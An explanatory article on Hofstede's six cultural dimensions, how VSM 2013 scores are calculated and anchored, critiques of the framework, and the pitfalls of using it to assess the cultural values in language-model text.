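# Hofstede's cultural dimensions and their limits for analysing AI-generated text

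## What cultural dimensions are and what they are used to find out about a text

Hofstede's cultural dimensions are six scales for comparing the values of national cultures. Researchers place each country on a scale using its people's average answers to survey questions about values. The country's position on that scale is its country score, which usually lies between 0 and 100 and has meaning only in comparison with other countries' scores. The Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede (1928–2020) introduced the first four dimensions in his 1980 book *Culture's Consequences*. Thousands of empirical studies have used the framework, according to *Measuring Cultural Dimensions* (Gerlach and Eriksson, 2021).

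Researchers now apply the same scales to text generated by language models, which are programs that have learned to produce text from a very large body of it. Chatbots run on such models, and the instruction a user gives one is called a prompt. People prompt chatbots for bedtime stories, wedding speeches and advice about their parents, and the replies contain assumptions about how families and workplaces should run. Researchers often use Hofstede's framework to describe those assumptions and find out whose they are. *Against 'softmaxing' culture* (2025), an essay critical of the practice, acknowledges that the framework is widely accepted in AI evaluation, but objects that no list of symbols, ideologies or habits of thought amounts to a culture, which is complex and keeps changing.

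### From the IBM surveys to six dimensions

The data for Hofstede's dimensions came from IBM, which surveyed its employees around the world between 1967 and 1973. Hofstede, who had founded the personnel research department of IBM Europe, had more than 100,000 questionnaires, and his first analysis covered 40 countries. As a psychologist, he began by comparing individuals, but this went badly. In *National Cultures, Organizational Cultures, and the Role of Management*, Hofstede (2011) recalls "a long struggle" before he noticed that the answers made far more sense as country averages.

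In outline, the researcher calculates each country's mean answer to each question. Some of these means rise and fall together. For example, in countries where more employees report that their colleagues fear to disagree with the boss, more also describe their own boss as autocratic. Statistical analysis identifies such groups of questions, and each group becomes a dimension. Hofstede found four, which matched the basic dilemmas that Alex Inkeles and Daniel Levinson had drawn from the anthropological and sociological literature in 1954: how a society handles inequality, uncertainty, the tie between a person and the group, and the difference between the sexes. The sample was attractive because the respondents all worked for one employer, often in similar jobs, so nationality was the main remaining difference between them. Critics, however, think the sample is too narrow to represent whole nations.

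The other two dimensions came from other researchers' work. Michael Harris Bond and colleagues surveyed students in 23 countries with a questionnaire of Chinese origin, and their results led Hofstede to add long-term orientation, initially called Confucian dynamism. Indulgence followed in 2010, based on Michael Minkov's analysis of the World Values Survey, a series of surveys of nationally representative samples. Minkov's analysis also extended the scores for long-term orientation to 93 countries.

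| Dimension | High score | Low score |
|---|---|---|
| Power distance | Less powerful people accept and expect an unequal distribution of power. | People question authority and want a more even distribution of power. |
| Individualism | People expect to make their own choices and to look after themselves and their immediate family. | People see themselves as members of larger groups, which settle their place in life (collectivism). |
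| Motivation towards achievement and success (formerly masculinity) | Society prizes achievement, assertiveness and material reward, and expects men to be tough. | Society prizes cooperation, modesty and care for the weak, and the emotional roles of men and women lie closer together (femininity). |
| Uncertainty avoidance | Unknown and ambiguous situations make people anxious, and they want fixed habits and firm truths. | People tolerate ambiguity and take the unknown more calmly. |
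| Long-term orientation | People see the world as changing and prepare for the future, for instance by thrift and education. | People take the past as their moral guide and honour tradition (short-term orientation). |
| Indulgence | Society lets people act fairly freely on their desire to enjoy life and have fun. | Duty comes before pleasure, and strict norms hold desires in check (restraint). |

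Some of the dimensions' names are misleading. Geert Hofstede's web page *The 6D model of national culture* explains that individualism is not egoism, and that uncertainty avoidance is about anxiety in the face of the unknown and has nothing to do with avoiding risks or following rules.

The Culture Factor, the consultancy that publishes current country scores and formerly traded as Hofstede Insights, renamed the masculinity dimension "motivation towards achievement and success" because the old name made some customers uncomfortable by treating gender as binary. According to its *Frequently asked questions*, neither the interpretation nor the country scores changed, so studies that use either name are using the same scale. Sources differ, however, on what the scale is about. Hofstede's 2011 chapter relates it to the division of emotional roles between women and men, his website relates it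 to how far a society endorses the use of force, and Gerlach and Eriksson relate it to a preference for achievement, heroism, assertiveness and material rewards. This hardly matters for country scores, which are calculated from survey answers, but it matters a good deal to someone deciding whether a story is masculine. A story about a woman who beats all her rivals to a promotion scores high if the scale is about achievement, and probably low if it is about keeping the roles of the sexes apart.

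### Values as the core of the onion

Hofstede pictures culture as an onion. The outermost layer consists of symbols, which are words, gestures, clothes and objects with a meaning that only those who share the culture recognise. The next layer is heroes, people who are alive, dead or imaginary and have qualities the culture prizes. The third is rituals, such as ways of greeting and religious ceremonies, which people carry out for their own sake. Hofstede calls these three layers practices, and an outsider can see them all. Values form the core. He describes them as strong feelings with a plus and a minus pole, such as good and evil, clean and dirty, or decent and indecent. Children acquire most of their values before the age of ten without noticing, so adults can rarely discuss them. Researchers have to infer values from how people act, including how they fill in questionnaires, though Hofstede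 adds that researchers should not always take the answers literally.

The six dimensions measure only values, which are the core of culture in Hofstede's model. He focused on them because his evidence indicated that national cultures differ mostly in their values, while organisations within a country differ mostly in their practices. A country's individualism score therefore does not show what guests eat at a wedding, which film stars people admire or how a niece greets her uncle.

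This is a problem for anyone who studies texts, because a story consists almost wholly of the outer layers. It contains names, dishes, places and festivals, which are usually called cultural markers because they tie a text to one culture. Its values show only through what the characters do and how things turn out for them. Hofstede also holds that the cultural meaning of a practice lies in how insiders interpret it. So on his own theory, someone who knows a country's six scores but nothing else about it cannot work out what a particular greeting in a story means.

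### Other ways of dividing up values

Hofstede compares the social world to a cake that can be cut in different ways, and accepts that there is no single correct set of dimensions. Three rival sets appear in research on AI.

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz devised a set of ten basic values for describing individuals, such as self-direction, conformity, security and benevolence, and a separate set of seven orientations for comparing societies. The GLOBE Project surveyed over 17,000 middle managers in 62 cultures and identified nine dimensions. Unlike Hofstede's scales, it measured practices as well as values. Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel reduced the answers to the World Values Survey to two axes, from traditional to secular-rational values and from survival to self-expression, and plotted societies on a chart of the two. The World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) is a recent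 version of that chart.

### Three questions about a model and its text

Each of these frameworks rests on a questionnaire, and the easiest way to apply one to a chatbot is to have the chatbot fill it in. Hofstede's current questionnaire, the Values Survey Module 2013 (VSM 2013), has 24 questions about values, four for each dimension. Respondents rate, for example, how important it would be in an ideal job to have work that family and friends respect, and how often subordinates are afraid to contradict their boss. A researcher can give a model these questions unchanged or add a persona prompt, an instruction to answer as a person from a named country or group.

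Asseri and Asseri (2026), in *Calibrated to Whom?*, put the 24 questions to JEV, a model that returns a probability for every answer option instead of writing text. They collected 288,000 answers in English and Arabic, using 12 Saudi personas, 12 matching American personas and no persona. Without a persona, JEV's answers were closer to those of its American personas than its Saudi ones, but distinct from both. Changing the personas from American to Saudi moved the answers in the direction of the difference between the two countries' Hofstede scores. Persona prompts may still not move answers far enough. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) reports that models fall in Catholic Europe on the Inglehart-Welzel map when they answer as a "typical person", and consistently short of the target country when they answer as someone from there.

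These experiments all concern the values a model states when asked. One can also ask which values a text that it writes expresses, and whether members of the culture find that text accurate and natural. An invented case shows how the answers can differ. Suppose a researcher puts the question about a respected job to a model, and it replies that this is of little importance, an answer that counts towards individualism. The researcher then asks the same model for a story about a young woman in Ahmedabad, the largest city of the Indian state of Gujarat, and gets this:

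> Nisha had the letter from Mumbai in her bag, an offer of the only job she had ever wanted. At breakfast her grandmother laid a khakhra on her plate, soft and steaming from the pan. "Your father has said no," she said. Nisha nodded, tore the letter in half and went down to open the shop.

The model's stated values are individualist, but in its story a father decides, his grown daughter gives way without a word, and the family shop comes before her own wish, all of which points to collectivism and high power distance. A Gujarati reader may have noticed a different problem at breakfast, where the khakhra is cooked fresh. Khakhra is a crisp snack that people typically buy or keep ready to eat, and *TALES* (Bhagat, Bhatt and colleagues, 2025) records this mistake in a story by GPT-4. Replacing the khakhra with thepla, a soft flatbread that families do cook fresh, would correct the error without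 changing the story's values, whereas putting Nisha on the train to Mumbai would change the values and leave the error in place. The same reader might also object that the obedient daughter appears in far too many stories about India, whether or not such daughters exist.

Even identifying the values in the passage takes some judgement, since a story can show obedience in order to condemn it. One more sentence showing Nisha in tears behind the counter would make it plausible that this story does so. The request for the story gave a character a home town but did not tell the model to speak as anyone, so it was not a persona prompt, and a finding about persona prompts may not apply to it.

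Researchers confuse the three questions partly because the term "cultural alignment" covers them all. It means how closely a model's answers or texts match the values or expectations of a given population. A researcher who brings a model's survey answers closer to a country's scores has improved alignment in one sense, but has not yet learned anything about the model's stories. *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (2026) warns that a benchmark, or standard test, can look cross-cultural yet test only a narrow part of culture, for example through trivia or questionnaires about national values.

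Measurements suggest a wide gap between the values models state and the values they act on. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave ten American and Chinese models a 40-item questionnaire on Schwartz's ten values. They then had the models choose between courses of action in 3,000 dilemmas from the forum site Reddit, with each of the four options representing a different value. The correlation between a model's stated values and its choices averaged 0.32, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. Among 47 Americans who took both tests it was 0.41, so people show a gap too. Any two models' choices correlated at 0.99 or more, but their questionnaire answers varied more. An analyst who had only the questionnaires might therefore report differences between models that hardly show in what they recommend. The result bears only indirectly on free text, because the models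 chose among options that GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5 had written instead of writing text themselves.

*Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (Yao, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the link is even weaker for people. More than 700 people from China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore filled in a Schwartz questionnaire and the VSM 2013, then ranked the values that should decide concrete situations. A person's Schwartz answers predicted which of two values they would rank higher in a situation with about 53 per cent accuracy, against 50 per cent for chance. This is partly because priorities shift with the topic. Participants gave conformity more weight than self-direction on law, rights and social justice, but much less on personal life choices. Noise may also have lowered the accuracy, because a language model translated the participants' own value terms into Schwartz's ten. The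 test also concerns individuals, whereas Hofstede's scores describe only countries. Still, the result makes it hard to believe that a questionnaire alone could predict which values will govern a story about a particular wedding or lawsuit.

No value survey measures whether insiders accept a text. For this reason, *Cultural Authenticity* (2026) does not use preset dimensions. It compares models' accounts of cultures with what 5,629 people in 13 countries had said, in their own words, was important in theirs. Bhagat and colleagues had 108 annotators from 71 regions of India mark misrepresentations in 540 stories written by six models, and 88 per cent of the stories contained at least one. That figure includes errors of logic and grammar, so the share with a cultural error may be lower. The researchers then turned the marked errors into questions, which the models answered correctly 76.9 per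 cent of the time in English and 59.8 per cent in Indian languages. A model may answer correctly that khakhra is a ready-to-eat snack and still write a story in which it comes hot from the pan.

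## Calculating and reading a country's scores

To place a new group of people on Hofstede's dimensions, researchers use the VSM 2013, a four-page form that is free for research. It has 24 questions about values, followed by six about the respondent: sex, age, years of schooling, occupation, and nationality now and at birth. Its manual, by Hofstede and Michael Minkov, gives the formulas and the conditions for using them. Papers on language models depart from the manual fairly often, either through misprints or by choice, and readers who can redo the arithmetic can notice when this happens.

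### From answers to an index

Every value question has five answers, numbered 1 to 5, but the scales do not all run in the same direction. Geert Hofstede BV's *Values Survey Module 2013 Questionnaire* (2013) begins with ten features of an ideal job and four matters of private life, which respondents rate from 1 (of utmost importance) to 5 (of very little or no importance), so a low mean indicates high importance. The next six questions, on topics such as health, national pride and how often subordinates are afraid to contradict their boss, have their own scales. The last four are statements, for which 1 means strong agreement.

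The researcher first calculates the country's mean for each question. In the manual's example, 57 people receive question 04, on the importance of job security. Ten of them answer 1, 24 answer 2, 14 answer 3, five answer 4 and one answers 5. The other three leave the question blank or circle two numbers, so the researcher excludes them. The remaining 54 answers add up to 125, so the mean is 125/54, or 2.31. Hofstede and Minkov advise against using more than two decimals, because survey data are not that precise.

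Each dimension's score then uses four of the 24 means. The researcher subtracts them in pairs, multiplies each difference by a fixed weight and adds the two results to a constant, C, that differs by dimension. In the formulas, m07 stands for the country's mean on question 07.

| Dimension | Formula | Questions, in the order of the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Power distance | 35(m07 − m02) + 25(m20 − m23) + C | the boss consults you; a boss you can respect; subordinates fear to contradict; nobody should have two bosses |
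| Individualism | 35(m04 − m01) + 35(m09 − m06) + C | job security; time for personal life; a job that family and friends respect; interesting work |
| Motivation towards achievement and success (masculinity) | 35(m05 − m03) + 35(m08 − m10) + C | pleasant colleagues; recognition for good performance; a desirable area to live in; chances for promotion |
| Uncertainty avoidance | 40(m18 − m15) + 25(m21 − m24) + C | state of health; feeling nervous or tense; a good manager may lack precise answers; nobody should break the organisation's rules |
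| Long-term orientation | 40(m13 − m14) + 25(m19 − m22) + C | doing a service to a friend; thrift; national pride; persistent effort brings results |
| Indulgence | 35(m12 − m11) + 40(m17 − m16) + C | having few desires; time for fun; others prevent you from doing what you want; being happy |

Suppose a country's means are 1.8 on question 02, 2.6 on question 07, 3.0 on question 20 and 2.5 on question 23. The first term in the power distance formula is 35 × (2.6 − 1.8) = 28, and the second is 25 × (3.0 − 2.5) = 12.5. The index is therefore 40.5 plus the constant.

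The signs in the formula follow from the direction of the scales. A high m07 means that people care little whether their boss consults them, and a high m20 means that subordinates are often afraid, so both raise the power distance index. The formula subtracts m02 and m23, so low values of these also raise the index. A low m02 means that people consider it very important to have a boss they can respect, and a low m23 means that they strongly reject having two bosses.

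Small changes in the answers have large effects on the index. If m07 rises by half a point, from 2.6 to 3.1, the index rises by 17.5 points, from 40.5 to 58. The same rise in m20 adds 12.5 points. According to the manual, countries normally spread over about 100 points on each dimension, so a half-point change on one five-point question can move a country's score by more than a sixth of that range.

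Some of the questions have little obvious connection to their dimension's name. A country scores higher on uncertainty avoidance when its people report poor health, because Hofstede and Minkov grouped the questions statistically rather than by subject. Characters in a story rarely rate their own health, so someone looking for uncertainty avoidance there has to use the dimension's verbal definition, which is a different measure from the questionnaire.

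The formulas in the table follow the manual. *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (Luther and Brown, 2025) and *Probing Pre-Trained Language Models for Cross-Cultural Differences in Values* (2022) give them correctly, but other papers do not. *Cultural Alignment in Large Language Models* (Masoud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives the second weight for masculinity as 25 instead of 35, as do *Cultural Alignment in Large Language Models Using Soft Prompt Tuning* (2025) and *CulFiT* (2025). *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives* (2023) gives both weights for power distance as 35, which would change the score in the worked example from 40.5 to 45.5. These may be only typing errors, but anyone who copies such a formula into a program will get wrong scores, and comparing countries does not remove the error.

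### What the constant does

The manual lets the researcher choose the constant, which can be set so that the scores fall between 0 and 100. Suppose three countries score −30, 5 and 40.5 before the constant is added. Adding 40 gives 10, 45 and 80.5, and adding 55 gives 25, 60 and 95.5. Both choices are legitimate and keep the gaps between the countries the same, but each country's score depends on the researcher's choice as well as on its people's answers.

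This is why a single score means nothing by itself, and why one cannot directly compare a newly calculated score with a published one. On Hofstede's published scale for power distance, the United States scores 40 and Saudi Arabia 95. The group in the worked example has an index of 40.5 before the constant is added, so it scores half a point above the United States if C is 0, and the same as Saudi Arabia if C is 54.5.

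Knowing the constants behind the published scores would help, but Asseri and Asseri point out that nobody reports them. Without them, Masoud and colleagues compared only the order in which a model and the published scores rank countries. Other studies measure distances between scores anyway. *CulFiT* measures a model's cultural understanding by the straight-line distance between its six scores and Hofstede's. Luther and Brown chose constants that spread all their results from 0 to 100, or centred them on 50 where the spread was wider or narrower. They called a model strongly aligned with a country if its scores were on average within 15 points of the country's. With such constants, replacing the model at one end of the range can shift every other model's score, and so change which country it appears to resemble. Their comparisons of one model under different prompts are safer when they concern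 the direction in which a dimension's score moved, because the constant cancels.

The manual describes a proper way to connect new scores to old ones, called anchoring. The new survey has to include at least one country that already has a published score. Suppose a researcher surveys nurses in the United States and in a country without a published score, and gets power distance scores of 25 and 60. The published American score is 40, so the researcher adds 15 to both results, which gives the new country a score of 75. If the survey includes several countries with published scores, the researcher adds the mean of the differences between their published and new scores.

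### Which samples can be compared

Anchoring works only if the nurses in the two countries are alike. Hofstede calls such samples matched, meaning that the respondents are similar in all measurable respects except nationality. Age, sex, education, occupation and the year of the survey all affect the answers. If one sample consists of students and the other of retired engineers, the formula will still produce a difference, but the researcher cannot tell how much of it is due to nationality.

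In *Replicating and Extending Cross-National Value Studies* (2013), Hofstede describes a mistaken comparison between new scores and his own. Oliver Fischer and Ahmad Al-Issa had given an Arabic version of an earlier module, the VSM 94, to 329 students from seven Arab societies at the University of Sharjah in the United Arab Emirates. They were surprised that the results differed from Hofstede's scores for the Arabic-speaking region. Hofstede replied that only similar scores would have been surprising, since his came from IBM employees around 1970. He explained that a new study usually reproduces the differences between countries but cannot be expected to reproduce the scores themselves. The students were reasonably well matched with each other, so the data did support a comparison among the seven societies, in which Syrian students scored highest on power distance and Egyptian students lowest.

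According to the same article, the published scores for the Arabic-speaking region were based on 141 IBM respondents from seven countries, 79 in the first round of the survey and 62 in the second. Hofstede left these countries out of the 1980 edition of *Culture's Consequences* because the samples were too small, and later pooled them into one region.

For new surveys, the manual recommends 50 respondents per country and rules out samples of fewer than 20, because one unusual respondent would have too much influence. In a sample of 20, one person who answers 5 instead of 1 on question 07 raises the question's mean by 0.2 and the power distance score by 7 points, compared with 2.8 points in a sample of 50. If a sample contains dissimilar groups, the minimum applies to each group.

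The manual also sets a minimum of ten countries for testing whether the four questions of a dimension are consistent with each other, because the test uses country means as its data and needs enough of them. Luther and Brown describe ten as the minimum for calculating the dimensions at all, but the manual allows a comparison of two countries. The researcher then has to assume that the questions are reliable.

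Translation is another source of differences that have nothing to do with values. The official download page, *VSM 2013*, offers more than twenty translations by other researchers, published "without quality control". These are worth checking because their wording may affect the answers. Asseri and Asseri gave JEV Saudi and American personas, which disagreed in English about having two bosses and about breaking an organisation's rules. In the official Arabic translation, the difference almost disappeared. They used only one translation, so they could not tell whether the Arabic language or this particular wording was responsible.

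### Why a country score does not describe a person

Even a perfectly matched sample gives a score only for the country. Applying a relation found between groups to the individuals in them is called the ecological fallacy, where "ecological" refers to analysis at the level of whole societies. It is a mistake because the relation between individuals can run in the opposite direction, as an invented example with two of the power distance questions shows. Three people in each of three countries report how often subordinates are afraid to contradict the boss, from 1 (never) to 5 (always). They also rate how important it is that the boss consults them, from 1 (utmost importance) to 5 (very little or none). Each cell of the table gives the answer about fear first and the answer about consultation second.

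| | First person | Second person | Third person | Country mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 1, 3 | 2, 2 | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |
| Country B | 2, 4 | 3, 3 | 4, 2 | 3, 3 |
| Country C | 3, 5 | 4, 4 | 5, 3 | 4, 4 |

As the first mean rises from 2 to 4 between the countries, so does the second, which means that more fear goes with less interest in being consulted. Within every country the relationship is reversed, and the people who see the most fear are those who most want the boss to consult them. In Country C, the person who sees the most fear cares more about consultation than either compatriot, although someone who knew only the country means would expect that person to care least. When all nine people are pooled, the correlation is exactly zero.

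The level of analysis also matters with real data. Hofstede (2019) recalls that Michael Harris Bond took his advice to analyse the data between countries and then found four dimensions, each of which correlated with one of Hofstede's. The manual accordingly rules out scoring individuals with the VSM 2013, and Hofstede and Minkov describe attempts to score another person as stereotyping. They compare nations to forests and persons to trees, which need different descriptions. The dimensions do not apply to companies either. When Hofstede and colleagues studied 20 organisations in two countries, the answers did not correlate in the way they do between nations.

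A mean does not show how much people's answers differ. If everyone in one country answers 3, while half the people in another answer 1 and the other half 5, both countries have a mean of 3.0, and the formula treats them alike. The Culture Factor maintains that a country score is still meaningful for individuals, because everyone in a country grew up within its culture whatever their personality. That may be so, but it only justifies expectations about the average, not about how a particular person would answer.

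A high score for power distance does not show that a particular Gujarati woman would obey her father, and a novelist whose heroine defies her father is no less Indian for it. Likewise, in the story of Nisha and the letter from Mumbai, India's scores cannot make the version in which she stays at home accurate or the version in which she takes the train inaccurate, because both are about one woman and the scores are population averages. Nor can an analyst give the story a power distance score, such as 70, because those scores are calculated from people's answers to a questionnaire.

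A country score can support expectations about averages. If a researcher gives a model the same request for many countries and collects many stories for each, they can reasonably ask whether the average story for one country shows more deference than the average story for another, and whether that difference matches the direction of the difference in the published scores. Using the same request for every country serves roughly the same purpose as matching respondents in a survey. Agreement with the scores would still describe only the collection as a whole, and every story in it could misrepresent the people it depicts.

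### Where published scores come from now

Anyone who makes such a comparison has to choose between two published sets of scores, which share a name but differ on individualism. Gert Jan Hofstede, Geert Hofstede's son and co-author, maintains the older set, from the 2010 edition of *Cultures and Organizations*, on the family's website. The website's chart tool shows these scores as full bars and uses striped bars for what he calls "guesstimates", which he advises treating with scepticism. The newer set is in The Culture Factor's *Country comparison tool*, which is free for non-commercial use. The company extended its list to 102 countries in 2022, updated the scores of several Arab countries in May of that year, and replaced the scores for individualism and long-term orientation on 16 October 2023.

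The new individualism scores are based on a 2017 study by Minkov and colleagues, *A revision of Hofstede's individualism-collectivism dimension*, with 52,974 respondents in 56 countries. *New developments in Hofstede's Individualism-Collectivism*, a guide for scholars and trainers, explains that critics had faulted the old scores for their age and unrepresentative samples, and had doubted whether the questions measured individualism at all. For countries the new survey did not cover, the revision used data from the World Values Survey.

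The revision changed some countries' positions considerably. The United States, which had scored 91, fell well behind the Netherlands and Sweden and now scores below Japan. The Culture Factor suggests that growing inequality may have lowered the American score, which would mean that American culture has changed. It also suggests that the old score may have been too high from the start, because the IBM sample was mostly white, whereas the new sample reflected the census.

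Gert Jan Hofstede rejects the new data in *Launching new Hofstede culture comparison tool*, partly because few observers would call Japan more individualistic than the United States. This argument is weak because surveys are useful precisely where observers' impressions are wrong. His better objection is that Minkov's individualism is a different concept, measured with different questions, and that giving it the same name does not make it fit Hofstede's other dimensions.

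The two measures overlap. *Individualism–Collectivism*, by Akaliyski, Vignoles and colleagues, re-examines Hofstede's scores and builds a new index for 102 countries. In the paper's *Online Supplementary Materials*, Hofstede's scores correlate at 0.74 with Minkov's across 37 countries, so each accounts for a little over half of the variation in the other. Minkov's scores correlate more strongly, at between 0.84 and 0.90, with three other measures, from the World Values Survey, the GLOBE Project and Schwartz. Minkov is one of the paper's four authors, but the GLOBE and Schwartz data come from independent projects. Minkov's scores are therefore the better supported measure of which countries are more individualistic today.

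An analyst who calculates individualism with the VSM 2013 formula and then looks up a country's score in The Culture Factor's tool is comparing two different things, because the formula still uses Hofstede's questions about jobs and the tool's scores do not. The older set of country scores does not match the formula perfectly either. Gerlach and Eriksson note that the published country data come from the original questionnaire and not from any of its revisions. The original power distance index, for example, used three questions, about employees' fear of disagreeing, their boss's style and the style they would prefer, and only the first has a close counterpart in the VSM 2013.

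Mixing the sets is riskier still. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) takes its reference scores from the Hofstede website and fills the gaps with The Culture Factor's. Two countries' individualism scores in such a list may differ partly because they rest on different definitions. The choice of source can matter just as much within a single country. Asseri and Asseri compare the published Saudi scores with those that Almutairi, Heller and Yen obtained with the VSM 2013 in 2021. The published scores are 25 for individualism and 52 for indulgence, while the VSM 2013 scores are 48 and 14.

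Japan scores as more individualistic than the United States in one of the two published sets and less individualistic in the other, so the choice of set reverses what an analyst would expect when comparing stories set in the two countries. A usable analysis therefore names the source of its scores and the date the analyst retrieved them. The date matters even for a single website. In the first week of March 2025, for example, a technical error at The Culture Factor caused its site to display older scores.

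## Deciding whether the scores are a sound yardstick

Critics have attacked Hofstede's scores since the scores first appeared. One of the most damaging critics is Michael Minkov, who supplied the sixth dimension and co-wrote the VSM 2013 manual. Individualism has held up fairly well under retesting, although some countries' positions on it have changed a lot. Uncertainty avoidance and masculinity have done badly. Because the objections do not affect all six dimensions equally, it makes little sense to accept or reject the framework as a whole.

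### Whether IBM employees can stand for nations

Brendan McSweeney, an accounting scholar, published the best-known critique, *Hofstede's model of national cultural differences and their consequences*, in 2002. He objected that some national samples were very small and that the employees of one company cannot represent a nation. He also accused Hofstede of equating country with culture, so that any difference between two national samples counted as a difference between two national cultures.

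The complaint about sample size is fair, because some countries contributed very few of the IBM questionnaires. Adam Komisarof and Plamen Akaliyski explain in *New developments in Hofstede's Individualism-Collectivism* that a country qualified for the 1980 analysis if at least four of seven occupational categories had eight respondents each, so 32 people could be enough. The ten countries that Hofstede added in 2001 had between 56 and 132 respondents.

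In *Dimensions do not exist*, Hofstede (2002) answered the second complaint by saying that he had measured differences between national cultures, and that any set of equivalent samples can reveal those. If IBM's engineers everywhere were 20 points more individualistic than their compatriots, every country's score would be 20 points too high, but the gaps between countries would still be correct.

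This reply works only if the bias was the same in every country, and it probably was not. IBM's staff were mostly educated and middle class. As Komisarof and Akaliyski point out, a middle-class person in France is close to the average, but in India the middle class is roughly the top 5 per cent. If IBM's French engineers were 5 points more individualistic than the average French person, and its Indian engineers 30 points more individualistic than the average Indian, the survey would place India 25 points too high relative to France, even if the samples matched perfectly by employer and job. Such a bias may help explain why India scored above Argentina and Greece on Hofstede's original individualism scale.

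Hofstede's stronger defence is that his scores agree with data from outside IBM. While teaching at a business school in Lausanne from 1971 to 1973, he gave a 17-item questionnaire to 362 managers from about 30 countries and many organisations. The main differences between countries reappeared, and translation could not have caused them because all the managers answered in English. Hofstede later compared his scores with other surveys, some nationally representative, and with statistics such as income per head, income inequality and the share of their budgets that rich countries spend on foreign aid. He counted about 90 significant correlations in 1980 and more than 400 in 2001.

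This is good evidence that the scores captured something beyond IBM, but the number of successes means little without knowing how many comparisons failed. Many national statistics also rise and fall with wealth, so a scale that measured only wealth would correlate with dozens of them. Hofstede himself reports that replications usually confirm most of the dimensions, but which ones they confirm varies from study to study. This could be because the studies are noisy or because some of the dimensions are weak.

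McSweeney (2010) later challenged the validations too, in *How Not to Do Cross Cultural Analysis*. He checked a case study that Hofstede had used in several publications to show the predictive power of his scores against other evidence, and found that it showed none. One failed case does not cancel 400 correlations, but it is a reason for caution when explaining a particular event or story by looking up a country's score and finding that it fits.

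Hofstede did not regard the dimensions as real objects. He used to write on the board for new students that culture does not exist, and he held that researchers should drop a dimension once it stops helping them explain and predict behaviour. Later researchers have applied this reasonable standard to each of his dimensions.

### Whether the questions measure the dimensions

The four questions for a dimension are supposed to measure one thing, so countries' means on them should rise and fall together once the researcher has reversed the questions that the formula subtracts. The usual measure is Cronbach's alpha, which is 4r/(1 + 3r) for four standardised questions with an average correlation of r. It equals 1 if the questions are perfectly correlated and 0 if they are unrelated. Researchers conventionally want an alpha of at least 0.70, which requires an average correlation of about 0.37.

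Gerlach and Eriksson calculated alpha for three of the VSM 2013 scales, using answers collected in 2019 and 2020 from 22,863 people in 57 countries. About four-fifths of the respondents were students. They also correlated the new country scores with the published ones and with scores from Vas Taras, Piers Steel and Bradley Kirkman's meta-analysis, a statistical summary of earlier studies.

| | Individualism | Power distance | Indulgence |
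|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha, all respondents | 0.04 | −0.71 | 0.31 |
| Alpha, female students aged 18 to 28 | 0.13 | −0.34 | 0.37 |
| Correlation with published scores | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.28 |
| Correlation with the meta-analysis (studies from 2000 to 2010) | 0.41 | 0.14 | not available |

These are very poor results. An alpha of 0.04 means that the average correlation between the individualism questions was about 0.01, so a country's answers to one question barely predicted its answers to the others. For power distance the average correlation was about −0.12, so countries that scored higher on one question tended to score slightly lower on the others. Restricting the analysis to young female students, a much better matched group, hardly helped. The new scores also did not agree with the published ones. The highest correlation, 0.28 for indulgence, accounts for only 8 per cent of the variation.

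Gerlach and Eriksson checked whether the students were unrepresentative by calculating a different measure, of how much people value autonomy, for the same samples. It correlated at 0.65 with the results of the World Values Survey across 46 countries, so the samples did pick up national differences. The check is not conclusive, because several VSM 2013 questions are about bosses and jobs, and many students have little experience of either. A survey of employees might do better, but Paul Spector and colleagues had already found low alphas, some of them negative, when they tested the VSM 94 in 23 countries. Hofstede replied that the scales had to be reliable because the country scores were known to be valid. That argument does not work for the VSM 2013, because Gerlach and Eriksson found its scores neither valid nor reliable.

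The published scores are better supported than the current questionnaire. In Hofstede's original data, alpha was 0.84 for power distance and 0.77 for individualism. Those figures may be somewhat too high, because he selected the questions from a longer questionnaire after seeing the answers. In their meta-analysis, Taras, Steel and Kirkman found that replications, many using other questionnaires, matched Hofstede's original country differences fairly closely, though less so over time. Gerlach and Eriksson note that researchers who failed to reproduce the scores may have found it harder to publish. The real match may therefore be looser.

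Researchers commonly test language models by giving them the VSM 2013 and comparing the results with the published scores. But a model that answered exactly as the respondents in each of the 57 countries did would get power distance scores that correlate at only 0.17 with the published ones, and a researcher might conclude that it had learned nothing about power distance. A poor match is therefore weak evidence against a model, unless the researcher also has people's VSM 2013 answers to compare it with.

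Restraint is half of the definition of the indulgence dimension, and one of the four questions asks how important it is to have few desires. Countries' answers to that question correlated at 0.02 with their published indulgence scores. A count of modest, self-denying characters in stories may therefore not follow the published scores either.

### Which dimensions survive in new data

Minkov began revising the model with Hofstede, but they disagreed about how much to change, and Minkov continued separately. In *A revision of Hofstede's model of national culture*, Minkov (2017) analysed existing surveys and the 56-country survey behind the new individualism scores. The survey company had selected the respondents for the 56-country survey by probability sampling. Minkov kept two of the six dimensions.

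| Dimension | Minkov's result |
|---|---|
| Individualism | Kept, with new questions |
| Power distance | Merged with individualism |
| Motivation towards achievement and success (masculinity) | Dropped |
| Uncertainty avoidance | Dropped |
| Long-term orientation | Redefined as flexibility versus monumentalism |
| Indulgence | Left out of the revised model, though Minkov has not explicitly rejected it |

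Masculinity did worst. In Minkov's data, countries that valued achievement also tended to value cooperation and kindness, the opposite of what the theory implies. The masculinity index also did not predict competitiveness, compassion, belief in gender equality or spending on foreign aid. The questions meant to measure uncertainty avoidance did not form a reliable scale. The dimension combines anxiety with a wish for firm rules, but in Minkov's data approval of restrictive rules and laws was unrelated to national anxiety. The uncertainty avoidance index also did not predict trust, xenophobia, innovation or the importance people attach to a secure job.

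Minkov had used different questions from Hofstede's, which could have explained the failure. In *A test of Hofstede's model of culture following his own approach*, Minkov and Kaasa (2020) therefore stayed much closer to the original method. They took questions about work goals and stress at work from the International Social Survey Programme, with over 50,000 respondents in nationally representative samples from 47 countries. Uncertainty avoidance and masculinity failed again, and Minkov and Kaasa concluded that both are artefacts of the IBM data, with no counterpart outside the company.

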